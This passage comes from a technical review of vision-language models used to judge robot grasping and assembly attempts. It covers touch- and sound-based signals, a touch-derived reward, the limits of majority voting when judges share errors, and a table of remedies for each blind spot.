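Sound has a similar role. *Audio-VLA* (2025) finds that contact sound helps a policy when the camera can't show whether an eraser is touching a whiteboard. In *PolyUMI* (2026), touch and sound together improved a robot's control of slipping objects but added little in a light-bulb-turning task, where vision supplied most of the necessary information.

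*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses touch to compute the reward itself. Sensors on both fingers measure how their surfaces deform, and a small network, not a VLM, estimates progress from these measurements. Its training target was t/T at step t of a successful attempt lasting T steps, and 0 throughout a failed attempt.

In a simulated gear assembly, a reward based on camera images rose quickly but stopped rising once the gripper reached the gear, while a reward based on touch kept rising until the gear was in place. When objects started in new positions, the camera reward was also less reliable, and the gap between its average scores for successes and failures shrank from 0.5 to 0.1. Using both rewards made learning faster.

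On a real robot, adding the touch reward raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%, but raised success at inserting a peg by only 10 percentage points. The comparison policy learned only from human labels of success and failure, so part of the gain may come from receiving a reward at every step rather than from touch. Wu and colleagues also had to train a separate reward model for each task.

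None of these studies measures how much adding force, touch or sound data improves a VLM's verdicts on failed grasps or insertions. FailBench's collections include unused force and sound recordings, so researchers could test this without filming new attempts.

### Errors that several judges share

A majority vote helps only when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the vote is right with probability

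p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges made independent errors and each was right with probability p = 0.73, roughly the level of FailBench's three strongest judges, a majority vote would be right with probability 0.82. The actual vote reached 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single judge, at about three times the cost. All three judges were wrong on only 134 of the 2,197 attempts, but a majority vote fails whenever two are wrong.

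The vote scored 0.55 on assembly. The formula gives 0.5 when p is 0.5, so adding judges whose accuracy is close to chance can't help much, even if their errors are independent.

Several judges can also filter labels. For the community videos in RoboJev's training data, Chen kept a label only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave the same answer with at least 90% confidence. If Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the attempt, it had to agree. This removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes difficult attempts and keeps any mistake that all the models make. A gripper-load check should share fewer errors with a VLM than a second VLM would, because it relies on different evidence.

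### Remedies by blind spot

| Blind spot | Remedy | Measured effect | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and grasping | Simulated misses and drops as training data | Better policies on five tasks with varied failures | Effect on real slips unknown |
| Contact and grasping | Load check during the lift | Rules out empty grasps | Wrong objects and loose grips |
| Contact and grasping | Joint readings turned into text | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 67% to 87% correct on long recordings | No separate result for failed grasps |
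| Contact and grasping | Touch-based reward | Cube pickup: 37% to 97% | Small gain on insertion; one model per task |
| Contact in assembly | Cropping to the deciding region | Gemini 3 Flash: 0.57 to 0.59 | Most of the errors |
| Contact in assembly | Vote of three judges | 0.55 | Most of the errors |
| Spatial relations and near-misses | Matched success and failure pairs | Critic based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 93.6% on familiar tasks | 74.0% on new tasks |
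| Unfinished attempts and unmet instructions | Changed instructions and shortened videos | RoboReward-4B: average error 1.450 to 0.845 | No gain on natural failures |
| Unclear standard of success | Conditions written before judging | GPT-6.1 Sol: agreement with a person 86.1% to 96.9% | Evidence missing from the images |
| Hidden objects | Wrist camera | Gains on some contact tasks, none on average | Views that the judge fails to reconcile |
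| Hidden objects | Permission to decline | GPT-6.1 Terra: declined 78% of unanswerable questions, up from 48% | Untested on robot recordings |
| Wrong object | Re-rendered rewards in *CriticHack* | Robometer: wrong-object failures up 1.9 points instead of 10.9 | Failed grasps and near-misses; needs a simulator |
| False successes in general | Prompt rewriting | Qwen3-VL-8B: accepted 0% of unfinished can placements, down from 26% | More missed successes on some tasks |
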